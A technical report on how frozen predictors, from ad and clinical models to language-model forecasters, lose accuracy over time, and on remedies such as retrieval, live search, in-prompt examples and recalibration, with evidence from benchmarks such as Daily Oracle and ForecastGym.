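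Measurements of accuracy go out of date too. Thomas and colleagues tried to predict the next year's scores of 19 openly available models on 12 tasks. Using each model's average score over all past years gave a typical error of 3.1 points, and using only the latest year's score reduced it to 2.0. In sorting scientific papers by subject, the same Llama model had the highest long-term average in all 11 years tested, although a Qwen model was better in 10 of them. A developer who measured how much accuracy freezing loses several years ago should probably measure it again before relying on the result.

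### Comparing the fields

FreshBench is not in the table because its main figures compare each model with its own earlier score. The political-tweet result is the five-year comparison by Luu and colleagues described earlier.

| Field | Study | Measure | Loss from freezing | Time frozen | Can predictions affect outcomes in normal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations at ByteDance | Yu and colleagues | AUC, against updates every 10 minutes | 1.29% | 1 hour | Yes, the model decides what people see |
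| Online ads, two public datasets | Yu and colleagues | AUC, against updates every 10 minutes | 0.19% and 2.24% | 1 hour | Yes |
| Online ads, Criteo data | Liu and colleagues | AUC, against updates every 30 minutes | 0.37 points | 2 days | Yes |
| Online ads, live test at ByteDance | Liu and colleagues | AUC, online against batch training | 14–18%, scale not defined | Not stated | Yes, including during the test |
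| Online ads | Ploshkin and colleagues | Model's advantage, with fresh inputs | About 0.05 points a day | Days | Yes |
| Online ads at Yandex | Ovchinnikov and colleagues | Model's gain | 3.40 points | 6 months | Yes |
| Suicide risk | Xiong and colleagues | Share of AUC above guessing, plain method | 5.14%, then 12.1% | 2 years, then 8 years | Yes, if doctors act on them |
| Politicians' tweets, by party | Luu and colleagues | Classification score out of 100 | 29.6 points | 5 years | Hardly |
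| Web text | Thomas and colleagues | Excess loss | Grows with the gap, more so for later years | 1 year or more | Little, in these tests none |

The rows use different measures, but some can be put on the same scale. By the hospital formula, the frozen ad model in the Criteo replay lost 0.37 of the 29.8 points that the freshest version scored above guessing, or about 1.2%. That loss over two days is about a quarter of the suicide model's loss over two years.

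Frozen models lose accuracy fastest in the fields at the top of the table, where predictions also have a lot of influence on what people do. For example, people can't click on a video that the model never showed them. The table can't show whether this influence causes the faster loss of accuracy.

The order of the fields partly reflects how soon outcomes arrive. A person clicks on an ad within seconds or not at all, so researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses in an hour. A forecast about the next year of a patient's life can't be scored for a year. Data volume also matters. ByteDance's dataset contains about five billion examples, enough to detect losses that would be too small to distinguish from noise in a hospital's data. A hospital model may therefore also lose a little accuracy every week without anyone being able to tell.

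The tweets are a counterexample because, among the slower fields, the model with less influence lost accuracy faster. A model that sorted politicians' tweets by party had no obvious way to change what politicians wrote, yet after five years it did about as well as guessing. The suicide model lost only about an eighth of its skill in eight years, although predictions in that field can have a large effect once doctors act on them.

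Another problem is that almost every figure in the table comes from a replay of old records. The tested model made its predictions after the events, so it could not influence them. The live test at ByteDance is the only clear exception, and it is also the hardest result to interpret. If such influence speeds up ageing, these studies would mostly miss the tested model's contribution.

These results may still include the influence of *other* models. The clicks in an ad company's records are clicks on ads that its live system chose to show. Suppose a video site's live model starts promoting a new dance craze on Tuesday. More people watch dance videos, and a model frozen on Monday does badly when researchers replay Tuesday's records, partly because of a change the live model helped to cause. This could explain some of the fast ageing of recommendation models, but none of these studies measures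 how much.

A model's influence on outcomes can also make it seem more or less outdated than it is. If a hospital gives extra help to patients whom the model flags, some who would have attempted suicide will not, and those correct warnings will count as false alarms and lower the model's score. In the shop example, by contrast, shopkeepers' early orders made an outdated forecast look accurate.

Comparing advertising with weather, where forecasts don't cause any of the drift, wouldn't isolate the effect of a model's influence on what it predicts, because the two fields differ in many other ways. A better comparison would stay within one field. For instance, a video site could freeze the same model for two random groups of videos and let its predictions affect what people see in only one group.

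## Telling missing knowledge from a changed link between evidence and outcome

Before retraining a frozen predictor, a developer should find out why it got worse. The predictor may lack a recent fact that it would use correctly if given it, or the evidence it already receives may now point to a different outcome. A developer can often fix missing facts by changing the inputs. If the link between evidence and outcome has changed, the usual remedy is to train on new outcomes, which the predictor may have influenced.

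### Stale knowledge and changed links

Let e be the evidence that the predictor receives and f a recent fact that it doesn't receive. Write "then" for the period its training data came from and "now" for the period in which people use it. In a case of stale knowledge, the outcome still depends on e and f together in the same way as before:

P_now(outcome | e, f) = P_then(outcome | e, f)

For example, suppose a minister announces in May that she will step down in the autumn, and someone later asks a language model frozen in January whether she will still be in office in December. The model can work out what such an announcement means, but it doesn't have this one.

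With a changed link, the same evidence now gives a different probability:

P_now(outcome | e) ≠ P_then(outcome | e)

In the shop example, the rate of shortages after a late delivery rose from 30% to 45%, leaving aside the effect of the forecasts. Giving the service this morning's delivery records doesn't help, because it already has them. Its estimate of the chance of a shortage after a late delivery is out of date.

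### Hidden context

A missing input can sometimes make the link between evidence and outcome appear to change. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, studied cases where the right answer depends on something missing from the learner's input, which they called hidden context. "Mild weather", for example, means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. Their practical example is a system that moves work off overloaded computers in a cluster. Whether a computer counts as overloaded depends on the kind of work it is doing, such as how much of it uses the disk, but the system's only input was the lengths of the queues. When the kind of work changed, the same queue length meant something different.

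Write c for the context. Then

P(outcome | e) = sum over c of P(outcome | e, c) × P(c | e)

If some contexts c become more common, P(outcome | e) for evidence e changes even though P(outcome | e, c) stays the same for every c. A predictor that receives c as an input can therefore stay accurate without retraining.

Suppose that in the shop example a shortage follows 60% of late deliveries when the ports are congested and 20% otherwise. Congestion affected a quarter of late deliveries in the training year, which gives the 30% the service learned. The next year it affected five eighths of them, which gives 45%. Assume that the service publishes nothing. The frozen service still predicts 0.30 and has a Brier score of 0.270. Retraining it to predict 0.45 improves the score to about 0.248. But a service that had port congestion as an input from the start, and was frozen at the same time as the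 first, would predict 0.60 or 0.20 and score 0.210. In this case the extra input improves the score more than retraining does, without any training on outcomes from the second year.

This only works if the old data contain every context that matters. If shops had instead cut their reserve stocks to a level never seen in the training year, adding a column for reserve stocks would not help, because the old records can't be used to estimate how often a late delivery empties the shelves at that level. Someone also has to be able to record the context before the forecast is due, which is often the main obstacle.

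Widmer and Kubat's algorithms don't require the context to be measured. They learn from a window of recent examples and shrink it, typically by 20%, when falling accuracy suggests that the context has changed. One version also stores old rules and tries them again in case an earlier context has come back. This form of online training relies on the learner receiving the correct answer right after each prediction. Measuring the context avoids both the wait for outcomes and the exposure to outcomes that the predictions have influenced.

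Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) give an example from real census data in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, though it compares two places instead of two dates. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. When they added education level and refitted the model, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people of the same age, sex and so on had a different chance of having a job there. The researchers had removed education from the data to create the problem, so the example shows that a missing variable can cause a loss of this size, but it gives little evidence of how often one does.

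A developer can also use their method, adapted to two periods, to check whether the link between evidence and outcome has changed at all.

1. Pool equal numbers of old and new cases and train a classifier to guess, from the evidence alone, which period each case came from.
2. Weight each old case by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. Cases that could have come from either period then count the most.
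3. Compute the frozen model's weighted loss on the old cases and on the new ones. The difference is the loss due to a changed link.

The rest of the drop comes from a different mix of cases, which can be easy to fix. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, and it scored 69% on the general population. Reweighting the same training data raised the score to 80%.

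The method can't identify the missing variable, so somebody who knows the field has to guess it. Looking for one is reasonable in tables of data about people. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the changed links that are common in such tables to missing variables and hidden common causes, and contrasts them with images, where people label the same picture the same way everywhere. An imperfect stand-in for the missing variable can also help. In the experiments in *When Shift Happens* (2025), adding more stand-ins reduced both the prediction error and the change in the link. The change in the inputs grew because the data now showed a change that had been hidden.

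### Supplying the missing facts

For a predictor that can read new information, such as a language model, there is a more direct test.

1. Choose cases on which to compare the frozen version with a freshly trained one, as in a backtest.
2. For each case, collect facts that arose after the freeze and were public before the forecast was due. Leave out anything that reveals the outcome.
3. Score both versions on every case, once without the facts and once with them.
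4. See how much of the gap between the versions disappears when both have the facts.

The fresh version has to receive the facts as well. Facts that help everybody would otherwise look like a cure for freezing. In the January-to-July example, invented results might look like this:

| Brier score in July | Without the facts | With the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen in January | 0.210 | 0.192 |
| Trained to the end of June | 0.200 | 0.190 |
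| Accuracy lost by freezing | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The facts remove 0.008 of the 0.010 loss, so about 80% of it came from stale knowledge. Without the second row, the frozen version would seem to have recovered 0.018, nearly twice what it had lost.

The remaining 0.002 could come from a changed link, an incomplete list of facts, or the model's poor use of those facts. Older text in the training data can outweigh a new fact. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed as new evidence came in. The models did much worse when a question needed the current answer, and they often gave the old one, because most of the literature in their training data was old. A model like that might keep giving the old answer even when given the new trial. One way to check whether a model uses new facts well is to give it facts about an invented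 event and see whether its forecasts move as they should.

The developer should also keep facts about events separate from statistics about recent outcomes. Telling a language model that 45% of late deliveries now lead to shortages would recover the loss from a changed link, so the test would mislabel the change as stale knowledge. If the service had been publishing its forecasts, the figure in its records would be 51%, which includes the effect of the stockpiling.

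An ordinary statistical model has no input for a new fact. The nearest equivalent is to add a column for it, refit on the old data only and test on the new cases, as Cai and colleagues did with education.

### Daily Oracle

The best-known evidence that supplying facts isn't enough comes from Daily Oracle, the benchmark in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025. It covers models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers collected six news articles a day from five large US outlets, from January 2020 to December 2024. They had language models turn each article into questions that someone might have asked before it appeared, then scored the questions against seven criteria and discarded the weak ones. This left 31,510 questions, of which 16,783 are true/false and 14,727 are multiple-choice. Guessing gets 50% on the true/false questions and 25% on the multiple-choice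 ones.

They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under three conditions.

In the closed-book condition, the models saw only the question. Over the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions, a drop of 13.9 percentage points, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple choice, a drop of 6.6 points. The paper's headline figures of 21.55% and 11.33% are these drops as a share of the starting accuracy.

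In the retrieval condition, a keyword search supplied up to five articles from the researchers' archive, all published before the answer came out. In some runs, the search also excluded articles published after an earlier fixed date. Mixtral-8x7B did better the more recent the articles were. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieved articles than without. Retrieval did not eliminate the downward trend.

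In the gold-article condition, the models received the article that each question came from, which contained the answer. Accuracy approached 90% but still declined over the years for most models.

The researchers concluded that the models' internal representations of language and the world were out of date, and that models need continual further training. In their summary for the general public, they wrote more cautiously that models ["may need fresh training to keep up"](https://icml.cc).

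### Whether Daily Oracle shows a need for retraining

The gold-article result is the main support for that conclusion. If a model is given the answer and still does worse on newer articles, missing facts can't fully explain the decline. Some independent evidence suggests that the text itself has changed. Thomas and colleagues, whose yearly models did best on text from their own year, also found that web documents grew longer over time and that an AI-text detector's estimates rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A model trained on older text may process such documents less well.

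But a model answering a question about 2020 could draw on its memory of 2020 as well as the article, while for late 2024 it had only the article. That difference alone would produce a decline. The newer articles may also have been harder for any model to read. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no refreshed model to give the same reading test.

The gold-article condition also fails as a test of supplying missing facts, because the article contains the outcome. A model trained up to the day before an article appeared couldn't have known the answer, so the jump to 90% reflects both the accuracy lost by freezing the model and the ordinary difficulty of forecasting. The retrieval condition is closer to the right test, but the search made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse, so it probably wasn't supplying the right facts.

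The closed-book decline has a similar problem, since much of it came before the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a stated cutoff of April 2024, and its true/false accuracy fell from 81.21% in 2020 to 74.38% in 2023. *LLMLagBench* found breaks in this model's knowledge at September 2023 and March 2024, so the true cutoff may be a little earlier, but most of the fall would still be within the training period. The researchers suggest that training collections contain less text about recent years. If so, the models were partly recalling the answers, and they recalled older ones better.

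If missing knowledge drove the decline, accuracy should fall faster after the cutoff. The table gives the average year-on-year change in accuracy for the five models with a known cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77% | −12.41% | −6.26% | −11.78% |
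| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83% | −1.96% | −4.23% | −18.54% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33% | −3.43% | +0.14% | −0.31% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | −1.95% | −6.50% | −2.21% | −1.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | −1.41% | −3.68% | −4.46% | −4.07% |

Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, which is weak evidence that the cutoff matters. The most striking fall is GPT-4's on multiple choice, which looks like what happens when a model can no longer recall answers. GPT-3.5 shows ageing most clearly, since all of 2022, 2023 and 2024 came after its cutoff. Its true/false accuracy went from 59.36% in 2022 to 57.11% in 2023 and 56.09% in 2024, and its multiple-choice accuracy went from 44.38% to 41.45% to 43.09%. Over the two years it lost about three points on true/false and one on multiple choice. Those losses are far smaller than the headline figures, and harder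 questions may explain some of them.

Refusals made the decline look bigger. The benchmark counts an answer like "I cannot predict the future" as wrong, and Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B refused 10–30% of the true/false questions, which pushed their scores below chance. Without those two models, the yearly average falls 9.5 points between 2020 and 2024 instead of 11.9. The decline also persisted when the researchers excluded refusals. Refusals seem to result from missing facts, because Mixtral's refusal rate dropped from 14–28% to 3–15% with retrieved articles and to 0.5–4.2% with the gold article.

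After September 2024, the researchers also switched the models that wrote the questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. This can't explain a decline that was visible years earlier, but it affects the last three months and so the end points of 50.74% and 51.69%. Some questions also didn't really require forecasting, such as how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before.

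Finally, accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend on questions written by people on forecasting sites, both on 12,438 of them and on a filtered set of 3,232. The researchers blame poor questions, few questions from the early years and a changing mix of topics. Those explanations are reasonable, but the evidence for a steady decline still comes from one set of machine-written questions.

Daily Oracle is decent evidence that models from 2023 and 2024 answered questions about newer events less well. *Are LLMs Prescient?* also claims that new information isn't enough and that models may need fresh training, which is more than the experiment can show.

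### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Daily Oracle with 2026 models. *OracleProto*, which tested 27 model configurations on forecasting questions, cites the benchmark but doesn't rerun it. Other recent work is relevant to parts of the result.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their results suggest that a model's accuracy on questions from before its training cutoff comes largely from memory. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, they scored about the same, 0.23 and 0.21. Each model's score got sharply worse at its own cutoff, so a change in the questions can't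 explain the decline.

Human forecasters did about equally well on questions from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. Some of the decline on Daily Oracle is therefore probably due to models no longer being able to recall the answers, like the drops on FreshBench.

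Scores can fall on newer material even when all of it predates a model's cutoff. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine current models on puzzles written by people, and all nine scored 6 to 24 points lower on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. Three of them, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, have stated cutoffs later than the newest puzzles, yet their scores fell by 6, 16 and 24 points. Either the new puzzles are harder or the models had seen more discussion of the old ones. Solving puzzles isn't forecasting, so this is only indirect evidence about Daily Oracle.

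One way to isolate missing knowledge is to measure it separately. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) grades four current models on factual recall and relates those grades to the models' forecasting errors. The forecast questions closed in September 2026 or later, at least 19 months after every model's stated cutoff, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

Daily Oracle still adds questions every day, so researchers could improve on the original experiment. They could take two versions of one model that differ only in when their training data ended, and give both the same new questions, with and without the news published before each answer was known. If the older version catches up once it has the news, it was missing facts. If it stays behind, and also answers less accurately when given the gold articles, the case for continual retraining would be much stronger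 than it is now.

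## Supplying current information while the weights stay fixed

A developer whose frozen predictor has fallen behind can try four things before retraining it. From the smallest change to the largest, the developer can retrieve documents for the predictor to read, connect it to live search or data feeds, put recently resolved cases in its prompt, or correct its output probabilities with a small adjustment fitted to recent results. The first two supply missing facts, so they mainly fix stale knowledge. Because the last two use recent outcomes, they can also correct for changes in how evidence relates to outcomes, but they can pick up the effects of the predictor's own published forecasts.

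### Retrieving documents

Retrieval means searching a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and adding them to the model's prompt. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a retrieval system for questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. It works like this:

1. Collect a dated archive, in their case about a million news articles from 60 outlets.
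2. Split each article into passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. Use a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. Do the same with the question, and pick the five passages whose numbers are closest to it.
5. Add those passages to the prompt and ask for an answer and a probability.

To keep this forecaster current, a developer adds new articles to the archive and leaves the weights alone.

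Retrieval raised accuracy by 9–18% across models of different sizes from different companies. To guard against leaks, Chandak and colleagues used only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date, so a deployed system that can read yesterday's news might gain more. But they tested retrieval on only 207 questions, all written from one month of Guardian articles, so the gain for any single model is uncertain.

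Retrieval helps little when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, unless a retrieved article reports the change, for example that late deliveries now empty more shelves.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed this field in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* but give no overall figure for what retrieval adds. They avoid ranking systems across papers because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found that many left out important details of how the systems worked. They report that systems combining retrieval and reasoning have come close to human crowds on some sets of questions. They also mention that in some forecasters that combine number series with text, meaningless filler improved accuracy as much as relevant text did. A good test of retrieval therefore includes a run with irrelevant passages.

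### Live search and data feeds

With live search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again based on what it finds before forecasting. It can reach pages published that morning, but the developer has less control over what it reads.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* tested eight recent models on 287 yes/no questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026, once without tools and once with search over a news archive and filtered web pages. All eight improved with search. After conversion from the paper's own index, Brier scores fell from 0.209 to 0.173 for GPT-6 Astra, from 0.236 to 0.183 for Kimi K3 and from 0.247 to 0.233 for Qwen3.6-35B. These gains are mostly several times the 0.01 lost by freezing the weights in the January-to-July example, but they don't measure how much of that loss search recovers, because search would help a freshly trained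 model too.

Models that read more pages tended to gain more from search (a rank correlation of 0.83). A model's accuracy without search was a poor predictor of its gain. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and its Brier score improved by only 0.021. With eight models this is suggestive at best, but a developer can easily check whether a forecaster with search access uses it.

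*AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared several search methods and found that the weakest, which didn't let the model direct its own research, did about as well as no search at all. *ForecastGym* gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the results of four commercial search services for the same questions. The model's Brier score ranged from 0.212 with the best service to 0.255 with the worst. Four different models reading the same results differed less, from 0.217 to 0.244. Any two services returned largely different pages, and about four in five pages appeared in only one service's results.

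A data feed directly supplies current values, such as this morning's stock levels. It suits ordinary statistical models, which can't process news text, but only if they were trained with the same kind of data as an input, as the model with congestion data was in the port example.

Market prices are an unusual feed because a price is itself a forecast. In *AIA Forecaster*, giving a model the market price closed about 42% of the performance gap between a model with no search and one that directs its own searches. Supplying the price takes little work, but a model that copies it adds no information of its own, so *ForecastGym* hides prices from the models it tests.

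### An older model with search and a newer one without

The scores in *ForecastGym* can be used to compare old and new models, though that isn't the paper's purpose. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Terra before the questions opened in September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol after they settled.

| Brier score on the same questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (older) | 0.260 | 0.217 |
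| GPT-6.1 Sol (newer) | 0.266 | 0.208 |

The older model with search beat the newer one without it by 0.049. Without search, both did worse than always answering 50%. When both had search, the newer model was ahead by 0.009, which is within the noise on 144 questions.

This is good evidence that a newer model is no substitute for current news, but weaker evidence that search can replace retraining. There is no sign that the newer model's training data included the outcomes, so the data probably ended before the events too. A fairer comparison would use a version of the older model trained on everything up to the day the questions opened, which *ForecastGym* doesn't include. The two models also come from different product lines.

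Search doesn't always make up for a weak model. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Qwen3.6-35B with search scored 0.233, worse than six of the other seven models scored without it. One of those six was Qwen3.8-27B, a later model from the same family, which scored 0.227.

### Recently resolved cases in the prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The developer does the following:

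1. Record each case with its evidence and, once known, its outcome.
2. When a new question arrives, pick recent cases that resemble it.
3. Put them in the prompt with their outcomes and ask for a forecast.

Current information in the prompt can correct a model's forecasts when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. Suppose that the shop service publishes nothing and its prompt lists the 40 latest late deliveries, 18 of which led to shortages. The model can then forecast a 45% chance of a shortage after a late delivery, although with the same weights it would forecast about 30% without the list.

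A predictor needs few recent cases to adjust to a change this large. If the true rate is r, the rate observed in n cases has an average squared error of r(1 − r)/n, which is 0.2475/n when r is 45%. The old forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225. The two errors are equal at 11 cases, so with 12 or more, copying the recent rate beats the frozen forecast on average. A real predictor faces many kinds of evidence, though, and needs about that many cases of each. If the rate had only moved from 30% to 35%, the errors would be equal at 91 cases.

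A prompt has limited room, so some systems store lessons from resolved cases instead of the cases themselves. Chang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastCompass*, sort questions into categories and keep notes for each. After a question resolves, a model reviews it with the later evidence, compares this review with the original forecast and revises the notes. For forecasts of an app's place in the download charts, for example, a useful note would be to give the app's recent movement more weight than its fame.

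They tested two 2025 models on two public question sets over four weeks. Their version of the Brier score sums the errors over all possible answers, so the figures aren't comparable with other figures in this report.

| Model and question set | No notes | Notes never revised | Notes revised weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
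| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

In three of the four rows, most of the improvement came from notes that nobody revised. Those notes probably improve forecasting in general, so they would help a fresh model too. The extra gain from weekly revision, between 0.008 and 0.027, is a better measure of adaptation to change, although revised notes also draw on more experience. Xu and colleagues consider it untested whether such memory follows drift better than fixed weights do.

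The kind of notes matters. On Prophet Arena, GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing from two general-purpose memory systems, scoring 0.149 with Mem0 and 0.150 with Reflexion, compared with 0.150 without memory.

### Correcting the output probabilities

Recalibration adjusts a predictor's forecasts without changing its weights. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. When the link between evidence and outcome changes, a frozen predictor's forecasts may all become too low or too high, and a simple formula fitted to recent results can correct them.

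A common formula works with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

corrected odds = A × (original odds)^b

A raises or lowers all the forecasts, and b makes them more or less extreme. To keep the arithmetic short, take b as 1.

Suppose the shop service now uses several warning signs and forecasts a 20% chance of a shortage in some cases and a 60% chance in others. Over three months it makes each forecast 100 times and withholds them all, so they can't cause stockpiling. Shortages follow 32 of the 20% forecasts and 74 of the 60% forecasts.

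1. Turn the forecasts into odds. 20% is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and 60% is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.
2. Find the A that best fits the results. Here it is about 1.9.
3. Multiply. The odds become 0.475 and 2.85, which are probabilities of 32% and 74%.
4. Apply the same multiplier to new forecasts. A forecast of 30% becomes 45%.

On these 200 cases the average Brier score falls from 0.222 to 0.205. The developer should check the improvement on later cases, because a formula usually scores better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

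With 200 cases, the developer can estimate A only roughly, to between about 1.4 and 2.6. With 20 cases the range would be about 0.7 to 5, and the developer couldn't tell whether to raise or lower the forecasts. Recalibration is a form of retraining that fits one or two numbers instead of millions, so it needs far less data than a full retraining.

The weakness of recalibration is that it treats all cases with the same forecast alike. In the port example, it would move every 30% forecast to 45%, whether or not the ports were congested, so it would do no better than retraining without the congestion data.

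Language models may need recalibration less than one would expect. In *ForecastGym*, the average forecast of four models was as well calibrated as the market price. The models trailed the market because they were only about half as good at giving different probabilities to questions that turned out differently, which recalibration can't fix.

Xu and colleagues describe a more elaborate corrector that also uses the text of the question and that outperformed fine-tuning a model for forecasting. They want researchers to compare correction and fine-tuning using the same data and computing power, because researchers may otherwise credit retraining with removing a distortion that a simple correction could have removed. A developer can make the same comparison before paying for a new version.

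### Google Flu Trends and ARGO

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a predictor that drifted even though its inputs were always current. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from search queries how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. Official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear, so a good estimate would give an earlier warning. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimates peaked at about twice the official figure.

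Google Flu Trends used each week's searches, so its errors didn't come from stale information. The link between searches and illness had probably changed. Heavy press coverage of flu can make healthy people search for symptoms, and Google's changes to its search page can alter what people type. More search data of the same kind would not have corrected this.

ARGO, a model published in 2015 by Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou, tracked the official figures much more closely. It differs from Google's model in two ways:

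- It has a new input, the CDC's own counts for the previous 52 weeks. The model can start from the latest official level and use searches to estimate what has changed since.
- It retrains every week, refitting its coefficients on the most recent two years. If a search term stops tracking illness, its coefficient shrinks.

Adding official counts as an input probably accounts for much of ARGO's accuracy. David Lazer and colleagues had pointed out in 2014 that official counts three weeks old were a better guide to current flu levels than Google's estimates. A developer could have added the counts once and frozen the model again. The weekly refit deals with later changes in how people search, so ARGO as a whole is an example of frequent batch retraining on a small scale. The retraining is fairly safe because a published flu estimate probably has little effect on how many people see a doctor with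 flu.

### Missing and misleading evidence

All of these methods depend on getting the right evidence to the predictor, and they often fail to do so. *ForecastGym* examined the 111 cases in which its models trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. A language model with access to the outcomes made these judgments, so the ratio is approximate.

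For a question about an album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000, and the useful signal was probably in sales-tracking data that search engines don't index. Sometimes the evidence is public but the owner blocks automated collection. Chandak and colleagues note that their archive lacks Reuters and the Associated Press, two of the largest news agencies, because neither allows it.

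Evidence can also mislead a model. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, search turned 41 bad forecasts into good ones and 11 good ones into bad ones, and another 76 were bad either way. A forecast counted as bad if the models' average Brier score was above 0.25. Some models trusted a specific rumour over a newer official statement. For one film, all the published box-office forecasts were too high, so search returned a mistaken consensus. Xu and colleagues add that live search can return fabricated web pages. An archive of vetted sources avoids most of them but may miss recent news.

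Good evidence may not change how a model interprets what it reads. One *ForecastGym* question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. All four models had read about the limit, yet three put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%. Xu and colleagues report that models generally respond too cautiously and inconsistently to events after their training data ends. On Daily Oracle, retrieved articles made one model worse. If a model misreads evidence in a consistent direction, recalibration may help. Otherwise the developer probably has to change the instructions or the weights.

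Adding more evidence stops helping fairly soon. Chandak and colleagues saw no further gain beyond five passages. *ForecastGym* compared a model that reread everything it had collected with one that kept short notes and read only the latest results. On their last forecasts, the first had a Brier score of 0.227 and the second 0.218, and the model with notes read about half as much text. But notes can preserve a mistake. Before a decision by Norway's central bank, all four models emphasized falling inflation in their notes, and the probability they gave to a rate rise drifted down. The market's forecast went up, and the bank raised rates.

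### Memory that gets worse

Notes and stored cases bring a new problem, because memory can get worse while the weights stay exactly the same. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure this. They ran ten memory systems through 50 simulated sessions, such as a user's changing budgets or a company's project decisions, and tested them at intervals on what they should still know. They separate four kinds of loss:

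- *Compression* is the share of facts that have disappeared from memory, usually because the system summarised them away.
- *Interference* is the drop in accuracy on facts that are still stored, as similar entries pile up around them.
- *Revision* is the share of changed facts for which the system gives an old value.
- *Maintenance* is the extra share of facts lost when the developer replaces the model that looks after the memory.

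The table gives the losses for four of the systems with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Lower is better.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, which stores raw text and searches it | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed notes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Consolidating, which keeps rewriting its memory | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
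| SimpleMem, which stores short extracted entries | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

A system that stores everything loses no facts but often returns outdated ones. A system that constantly rewrites what it has stored keeps the latest values but loses nearly everything else. Outdated values are probably more dangerous to a forecaster than missing ones, since a forecast based on last month's interest rate looks as confident as one based on today's. AgingBench tests recall, so it doesn't show how much either problem would hurt a forecast.

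Zhu and colleagues also describe how to find the stage that needs repair. The system answers the same questions three times, once normally, once with a perfect search of its own memory, and once with the relevant parts of the original history. If accuracy is 50%, 70% and 95% (invented figures), then search accounts for 20 points of the loss, writing to memory for 25, and the model's use of the evidence for the last 5.

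A developer who skips this check might replace the model when the problem is in the search. Naive RAG's interference loss was 0.37 with both GPT-4o mini and the much newer GPT-6 Luna.

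## How a predictor with fixed weights can still adapt to its own influence

Freezing a predictor's weights stops training from updating them on the effects of its forecasts, but those effects can still change what it predicts. The model may work out what a forecast will cause and answer accordingly, or it may read the results of its earlier forecasts in its prompt or memory. A developer who chooses among frozen versions by their live scores may also end up keeping the one that influences events most.

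### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In the shop example, repeated retraining took the forecast to 56.25%. A frozen language model could reach the same forecast in one step. If it has read that shoppers stockpile after a warning, it can allow for the extra demand by solving p = 0.45 + 0.2p, and publish 0.5625. This is the most accurate forecast it can publish once shoppers' reactions are included, and the model gives it without having been rewarded for causing stockpiling.

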